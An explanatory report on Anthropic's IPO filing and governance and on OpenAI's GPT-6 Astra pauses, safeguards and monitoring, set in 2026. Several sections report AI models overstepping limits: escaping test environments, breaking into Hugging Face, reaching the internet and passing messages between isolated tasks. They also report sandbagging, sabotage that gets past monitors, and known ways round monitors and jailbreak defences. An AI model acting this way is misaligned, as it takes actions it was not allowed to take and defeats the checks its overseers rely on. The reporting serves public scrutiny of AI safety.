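Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", a passage that Stanciuc (2026) singled out in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. When Anthropic filed, it had been in open conflict with the federal government for months.

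Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the department considers a danger to national security.

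Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case when Nolan described the dispute on October 26. In the S-1, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and says customers could delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

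The dispute is the filing's clearest case of Anthropic accepting a commercial loss over how its models may be used. It shows the company will sometimes refuse a powerful customer. It is weaker evidence about launches, because Anthropic refused particular uses of models it was already selling and kept selling those models to other customers.

### Who could stop a launch

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on ordinary releases without a shareholder vote. An outsider who wanted to stop a launch would have to work through the board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. Control of the board depends on five classes of stock, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail.

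| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
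| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The board has seven seats. Shareholders fill three of them in the general vote, and the co-founders can choose those directors even if every other shareholder objects. The Trust elects the other four, though filling one of those seats requires additional approval. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

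The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, so they would keep it after giving away 80 percent of their stakes, as each has pledged to do. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the founder share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founder share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

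This arrangement was new. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described it as a way to protect the founders from outside shareholders. The arrangement weakens the argument that Wall Street can now force Anthropic to launch, because investors who disliked a delay could not vote the founders out. But they could still sell their shares. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so a one-dollar fall in the share price costs each of them about $240 million on paper, before any gifts.

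The Trust is the strongest check on the founders because it can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The trustees choose their own successors. In October, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was vacant. Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but Mowshowitz thinks they are suited to ensuring good corporate governance, not to judging AI safety. They could recognize a chief executive who ignored the rules, but would probably need outside advice to decide whether a classifier was strong enough.

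A vacancy on Anthropic's board can matter more than a vacancy on the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) reported that in early October the board had three directors chosen by the Trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty seat for the Trust to fill. The chief executive broke ties under the rules at that time, so if the board had split evenly over a launch, Amodei could have made the decision, even though the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

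The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust, which is supposed to check them. According to Mowshowitz, they can do so if the employees vote with them. More than 500 employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, so employees might refuse to help override the trustees on a question of safety. But they also own stock and may want its price to rise.

Suppliers have no general vote despite their large stakes. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, before a small dilution from extra shares in the offering. Suppliers' influence comes from contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that holding these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

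Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more freedom to delay a launch. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who gave up revenue to prevent serious harm could defend that decision as part of their duty. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so they could usually defend a launch too.

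Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over this balancing only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model can't sue on this ground without owning stock.

Enforcing the Trust's own agreement is far more expensive. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares, have held them for a year beforehand, and keep them throughout the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) puts the total number of shares, across all classes, at about 13.1 billion. If half of them belonged to the defined group, 10 percent of that group would cost about $54 billion at the offer price of $83. In practice, enforcement depends mainly on the trustees, the company and the founders, who have separate rights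 to enforce the agreement.

### What investors can sue over

The State of AI argues that a warning in Anthropic's prospectus differs from the company's earlier warnings because the company is legally liable for what it tells prospective investors. That liability comes mainly from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone.

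Investors can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, although these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The prospectus lists 22 such banks on its cover. Each had a financial reason to question Anthropic's statements about safety, but the banks don't publish what they asked or learned. The SEC doesn't vouch for those statements either. According to the cover, it has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

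Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy carries less legal weight than the prospectus. The company wrote the policy for itself and can rewrite it, apart from the duties that California and the European Union have added. A buyer of the company's shares would have a legal remedy if the prospectus made a false factual statement about safeguards, but people who chose their careers because of Anthropic's old promise to pause had no obvious remedy when the company dropped it.

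Suppose Anthropic had written that its cybersecurity filters screened all public traffic, but they missed a tenth of it. An investor bought 100 shares at $83, and the price fell to $60 when the truth came out. The investor could claim up to $2,300, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. A hospital attacked through the unscreened traffic could claim nothing under Section 11, because the law compensates buyers of shares for financial losses.

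Statements of opinion are harder to challenge than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A statement such as "we believe the risk is low" is therefore legally safer for a company than a claim about how many attacks its filters stopped.

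A company can also protect itself by disclosing a danger. If Anthropic warns that attackers have circumvented its safeguards and another attacker does so, investors can hardly complain that they didn't know it could happen. The past tense matters because in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security problems might occur but hadn't disclosed one it had already found. Companies thus have a strong reason to admit past failures and to list many possible future ones, so the length of Anthropic's list is weak evidence of how likely its managers think each danger is.

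These incentives may help explain why Anthropic warned investors about the threshold for automated research on November 2, then judged a week later that Fable 5.2 had not crossed it. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic could have been sued for understating in the prospectus how close it was to the threshold, and could have faced a delay if it had reported in the system card that the model had crossed it.

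Securities law also doesn't require Anthropic to follow the release process it described. The company can change its policy after the sale, or launch a more dangerous model, as long as it doesn't mislead investors about doing so.

### Whether the listing set the launch dates

Anthropic released Fable 5 eight days after it submitted a draft S-1, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Readers might naturally suspect that the listing drove the timing of both releases.

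| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft S-1 |
| June 9 | Launch of Claude Fable 5 |
| September 1 | Launch of Claude Fable 5.1 |
| October 26 | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly |
| November 2 | First amendment, with third-quarter results |
| November 9 | Launch of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 10 | Second amendment, with a price range of $70 to $78 |
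| November 18 | The SEC declares the registration effective; Anthropic sets the price at $83 |
| November 19 | Trading begins |
| November 20 | The offering closes |

The case is weak for June. When Anthropic announced the draft, it said only that the submission gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review. Investors could not buy shares for another five months. A successful product launched in either June or July would have helped by then.

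The November dates fit the suspicion better. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts a road show, the meetings at which it presents itself to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, so its road show could begin no earlier than November 10. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9. It then priced the shares above the range it had given on November 10 and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The higher price doesn't show that the new model contributed to the strong demand, which could have had many causes.

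But Anthropic might have launched then anyway. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 84 days after Fable 5, and the next launch came 69 days later. If the restricted release of Mythos Preview on April 7 counts as a launch, Fable 5 followed it by 63 days. A gap of 63 to 84 days after September 1 would put the next launch between November 3 and November 24.

Trading began on November 19, so 16 of the 22 days in that window fell before it. The chance of a launch before trading began would have been 73 percent if Anthropic had ignored the listing and every day had been equally likely, and close to 100 percent if it had been determined to launch first. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should therefore raise the probability that the listing influenced the timing only from 50 to about 58 percent. Three gaps are too few to establish a rhythm with confidence, but the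 calculation shows that the order of events is weak evidence of such influence.

The run-up to a listing contains many notable dates. The launch on the eve of the earliest possible road show looks more telling, but a launch just before the public filing, the announcement of the price range or the first day of trading would have looked just as suspicious.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. If Anthropic expected that, it had a good reason to launch first whether or not it was going public, since customers comparing the two models would already have access to Fable 5.2. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic knew about OpenAI's plans.

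Slower growth and an operating loss gave Anthropic another reason to want a better model on sale soon. Rijo's figures imply that revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. In the third quarter it rose 47 percent, to $17.0 billion. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts and charges for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz thought that users had disliked several recent Opus models and been impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

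The slowdown and the listing are hard to separate, because weak growth hurts more when investors are about to value the company. Fable 5.2 came too late to affect the results in the prospectus, which run only through September 30, but it could still raise investors' expectations for later quarters.

Anthropic also held back at least one model while it prepared to go public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. The company was not slowing development in general. Holding the model back suggests that Anthropic did not rush everything it had to market, but a company can also do this because a model costs too much to run or needs more work.

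The public evidence doesn't show that the listing brought the November launch forward, though it probably made a delay past the middle of the month less attractive. For safety, it matters more whether anyone shortened a test or accepted a weaker result to keep the launch date, and outsiders can't tell that from the timeline.

Anthropic's internal launch plans could show whether its listing set the release date for Fable 5.2. If a plan from before the company settled its listing timetable already gave early November, the listing did not set the date. If someone moved the date after the banks proposed a timetable, the suspicion that the listing set it would be much stronger. The test schedule and the record of the release decision would show whether staff asked for more time and why they did or didn't get it. Messages between Anthropic and its banks about the launch would also help.

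Most of these papers will stay private unless a court or Congress demands them. Outsiders can compare the earlier drafts of the S-1 with the October version to see how Anthropic changed its account of safety and delay. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, here mid-December at the earliest. Those letters could show whether the SEC questioned a safety claim, but they are unlikely to explain why Anthropic chose a particular launch date.

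### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. He took this as a reason to leave. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for dropping its promise to pause.

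On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want faster AI development. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

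The S-1 supports the factual part of the accusation, since Anthropic presents self-improvement as necessary for its business. Whether this makes the company unsafe depends on what would happen if it stopped. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. This is a serious answer to the demand that it stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the company should also tell investors that it must win the race. Each developer that makes the same argument also gives the others another reason to keep going.

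### OpenAI's listing

Anthropic was publicly traded by early December, but OpenAI was not. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) described an OpenAI listing as "potential" and reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic after its share sales.

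That doesn't show how far OpenAI's preparations have gone, because a company doesn't have to announce that it has submitted a draft S-1, and Anthropic's stayed confidential for almost five months. A public S-1 from OpenAI would let outsiders compare what the two companies tell investors about delay, self-improving AI and failed safeguards. It would also show whether OpenAI's board could stop a launch against the wishes of its largest shareholders.

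## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models: two pauses, new rules and a launch

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the second half of 2026. Between the pauses, on September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra. This was the first model it had rated Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face |
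| August 7 | OpenAI says Astra may be Critical and pauses work on it that falls short of new security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and promises to revise its framework |
| September 3 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 22 | Launch of two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
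| October 1 | The halt ends |
| October 23 | OpenAI describes its new offline training environment |
| Mid-November | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The August pause

Two events led to the first pause. In July, models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

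The other event concerned Astra, which was not involved in the breach. After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that decision restricted who could use a finished model.

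The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed on August 18 applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first.

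OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some training runs in which models used tools. METR later reported several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring system in use in July. In the new system, detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system surfaces a concern, even if staff meet both deadlines.

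### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish when a person has given it only a general goal.

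Axios reported that OpenAI had to slow work on Astra until it had the required safeguards, because the framework requires them for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The August restrictions on Astra were therefore partly an example of a company following its published policy to its own disadvantage.

The July breach showed a gap in that policy. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the requirement to minimize a model's risks during development did not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face. They caused damage before OpenAI had to decide whether to release them.

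Press reports described OpenAI's response as a complete rewrite of its safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it an admission that the framework was outdated, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the text dated from 2023. In its own post, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and gave no date. It launched Astra under the existing framework sixteen days later.

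### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, but was below High in AI self-improvement.

The strongest evidence on cybersecurity comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra but could not give it ideas or steer its research. They asked it to break into a widely used browser that OpenAI did not name. The model could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in no more than 12 hours.

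In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold concerns well-protected targets, OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it gave more weight to its own tests, which were more worrying.

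OpenAI also discounted Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, the Chrome test that Anthropic had used. The test is built on known flaws, and in one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from its training and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

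In biology, Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. It came closest on the test of predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Readers can see from these scores how far the model was from a different rating, information Mowshowitz had found missing from Anthropic's biology exercise. But three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary. It set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

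In one test of AI self-improvement, OpenAI gave models 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, below the company's threshold. OpenAI measures what a model can do on such tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its research is progressing, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

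### How OpenAI argued that it could sell a Critical model

OpenAI's argument begins with two ways Astra could cause a disaster. A criminal or hostile state might use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model might take harmful action that nobody asked for. The company considered three catastrophes in particular: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of power or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system costing billions of dollars. It then set out several layers of protection.

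| Safeguard | How it works | Limit that OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Astra learns to decline forbidden requests | Some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model |
| Misuse monitoring | A fast classifier flags dangerous topics, and a second model judges the answer and can block it | An attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts |
| Account enforcement | Suspicious accounts face stricter refusals, suspension or a ban | It can also affect legitimate defenders |
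| Trusted access | Vetted defenders get help that others can't | Someone could take over a vetted user's account |
| Misalignment monitoring | An automated system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation | Harm can occur before it steps in |

These layers protect best when they have different weaknesses. In a test without the outer layers, Astra resisted 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor caught nine out of ten attacks, whether or not they got past the model, it would reduce the share that succeeded against Astra from 8.5 percent to 0.85 percent. If it shared some of the model's weaknesses and missed half of the attacks that got past the model, 4.25 percent would succeed. In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce shared weaknesses.

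OpenAI tested the combined safeguards by attacking them with automated systems that, unlike real attackers, could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety policies. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The automated systems found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI says it added defenses against them. Four private testing companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

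Trusted access determines how much of Astra's hacking ability a customer can use. Vetted defenders use a system called Daybreak Blue. With it, Astra completed 92 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, compared with 2.4 percent without that access. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a wider set of requests for advanced hacking. Individuals who want this access must verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

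The launch was also gradual. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that customers in the Daybreak program got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and business customers would follow. Anthropic had taken two months to go from a restricted release of Mythos Preview to general sale of a model in the same class.

OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report behind the decision and withheld details that could help attackers. Outsiders can't see whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, or how much remaining risk the group accepted.

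### A model that is harder to watch

OpenAI argues that Astra would not cause harm by itself, mainly because it was trained to behave well. In one test, researchers gave models hacking problems they could rarely solve, along with access to a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6 percent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

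Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the test with the shortcut relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face breach. These changes matter because a model can learn to avoid one kind of trap without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Readers can see from the card's change log that OpenAI made them after customers had begun using the model.

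Monitoring is supposed to catch misbehavior that training fails to prevent, but Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so undetected. When they told it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes get past internal monitors.

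OpenAI responds that these failures occurred because people told the model to evade the monitors, and that without such instructions, Astra breaks security rules less often than its predecessor. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the case for launching depend more on the alignment tests. If those tests missed a harmful tendency, the monitors would be less likely to catch it in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

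The monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It runs while the model works and does not hold each action for approval. For some requests sent through OpenAI's API, the system can raise an alert but can't connect the steps of a long task or pause the task automatically.

### The September halt

On September 20, 17 days after the launch, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The halt lasted until October 1 and, unlike the August pause, covered evaluations as well as training. OpenAI had spent weeks in August isolating its research systems from the internet, but that work had not been enough.

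The halt did not apply to products, so customers would have had little reason to suspect that OpenAI had stopped anything. The company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the third day of the halt, and on September 29 it added a section to the Astra card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, three weeks after training resumed, describes what the company changed. Its most capable models now train without live internet access and use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the barriers around the training environment. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings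 support the decision to pause training, because they suggest that the September incident was not a single careless mistake.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

During the halt, OpenAI also published its guidelines for safety cases. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

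A safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the model can't affect anything outside its test environment. The developer would support this with a description of the barriers and the results of attacks on them. It would then have to show that if the model did escape, monitors would notice and staff could stop it before it did serious damage. The September incident would be direct evidence against the first claim, so OpenAI would have had to explain why it was safe to resume.

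By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review when a model moved from research to staff use, and another when it moved to release. Astra had gone through an early form of this process. Before OpenAI's staff could use it widely, the model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders decided on the public release.

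OpenAI also improved its ability to stop a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it reported that a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though noticing the problem before giving that order may take much longer. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically, without waiting for an order, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

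OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the time it published this account. It rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity too, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute in December supported that rating for both models. The safety figures in the September card can't be assumed to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, because a new model can be more vulnerable to jailbreaks, or better at hiding its reasoning, even if its developer keeps the same safeguards. The most useful comparison for an outsider would come from repeating the September jailbreak and monitoring tests on the new model.

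### The clause on rivals

The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Astra was an obvious occasion to use this clause, since OpenAI was launching its most dangerous model while competitors were releasing new models every few months.

There is no public sign that OpenAI relied on the clause. The system card's explanation of the release decision relies on OpenAI's own safeguards, which the company calls its strongest yet, and does not cite weaker safeguards elsewhere. Using the clause without the public acknowledgment that the framework requires would have broken OpenAI's own rule, but outsiders would probably not have found out.

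The clause was also probably still in force at the launch, since OpenAI had said it would revise the framework but was still working on new rules in late September. A revised version could keep the clause, remove it or extend it to training. Extending it would matter most, because OpenAI could then respond to a careless rival by relaxing the controls on its own unreleased models, even though the rival's carelessness would not make those models less likely to escape.

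From September, other developers could also point to Astra to argue that their own models added little risk, because the public could already buy similar hacking ability from a competitor. Anthropic could not make that argument for Mythos 5 in June. The comparison would be fair only if the developer's safeguards were as strong as OpenAI's, because most Astra customers can't use the abilities that led to the model's Critical rating.

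### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. It wrote in August that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The clearest figure is for the new monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the total computing power were fixed, those models could do about 17 percent less work, because work that took 100 units of computing power would now take 120. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

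OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. It launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its first pause, and published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 late that month, around the time of OpenAI's second pause. Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind its competitors in the pace of releases by early September.

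Even so, the pauses appear to have delayed OpenAI's products only briefly, if at all. Astra came out 27 days after the company announced that the model might be Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra followed ten to eleven weeks later, despite the September halt. That gap is similar to the nine to twelve weeks between Anthropic's Mythos and Fable launches from April to November, though Anthropic released other models in between.

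The delay to the largest training run may prove more expensive, because its effects would appear only in later models. OpenAI also had other uses for its computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. A company short of capacity loses less by pausing a training run if it can use some of the chips to serve customers. That does not show that OpenAI paused to free up chips, but it makes the pause weaker evidence that the company was making a sacrifice.

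### Whether a leading developer can stop alone

OpenAI paused twice without any competitor promising to do the same, and still launched leading models afterwards. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about a pause lasting months or years, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might have required.

The danger OpenAI faced also made it easier to act alone. A company that stops its own model from breaking into other people's systems prevents those break-ins whatever its rivals do, and protects itself from lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment. OpenAI therefore had strong selfish reasons to pause after July, stronger than a developer would have when facing a danger spread across the whole industry.

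A skeptic could go further and say that the pauses were repairs any responsible company would make after such a failure, and that OpenAI presented them as restraint. OpenAI resumed as soon as it considered its systems secure, and it kept selling its best models in the meantime. When it announced that Astra might be too dangerous to develop normally, it also told customers how capable the model was. Siddiqui's headline shows that some observers gave the company little credit.

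This reading is right about the scope of the pauses, but it underrates two decisions. OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be Critical before it had finished testing, when it could have waited for a more convenient result. In September, it stopped evaluations as well as training, although the internet access it had discovered was limited. Outsiders can't see a company's training runs, so they can't measure how much work stopped on either occasion. They have to rely on OpenAI's account, except where others have confirmed details, as the White House official did about the delay.

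OpenAI doesn't present its pauses as a model for other developers to follow on their own. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported on September 11 that Sam Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Nine days later, OpenAI paused on its own. In a later post on AI policy, it promised to work for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop".

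In November, OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal, under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not said what a developer would have to show to pass. Astra was harder to monitor than the model it replaced, so a strict version of that check might have delayed its September launch.

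## Launches with late, thin or missing safety documents

Anthropic and OpenAI published hundreds of pages about their main 2026 launches, so critics had claims to dispute. Other developers, and sometimes OpenAI, have released models with documents that came weeks late, covered a different version or skipped some of the main dangers. Customers and researchers then have to trust the developer's judgment while the model is already in use, though a missing document doesn't show that the model is unsafe or untested.

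### GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, without a system card of its own. Two researchers discovered this after spending $6,000 to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on Pro by mistake instead of on the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3 percent without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for published safety results to compare with their own and found none, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026; "SOTA" means state of the art).

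They guessed that Pro was the world's strongest model on dual-use biology (research that can serve medicine or weapons) until Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks later. The guess relied heavily on one benchmark, which tests reading figures, a small part of making a weapon. Their post was mainly about GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 with the same gap.

Readers soon corrected part of the argument, and the two researchers added a prominent edit. The gap went back at least to o3-pro, an earlier model, and others had already complained about it. Pro also appears to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and pick the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. One commenter thought OpenAI considers any software built around a model safe to release if the model itself is, because the safety tests should already allow for users who build such software with bad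 intentions. OpenAI did not reply in the discussion.

Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time, and the software always recognizes a correct answer, eight attempts raise the success rate to

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94 percent.

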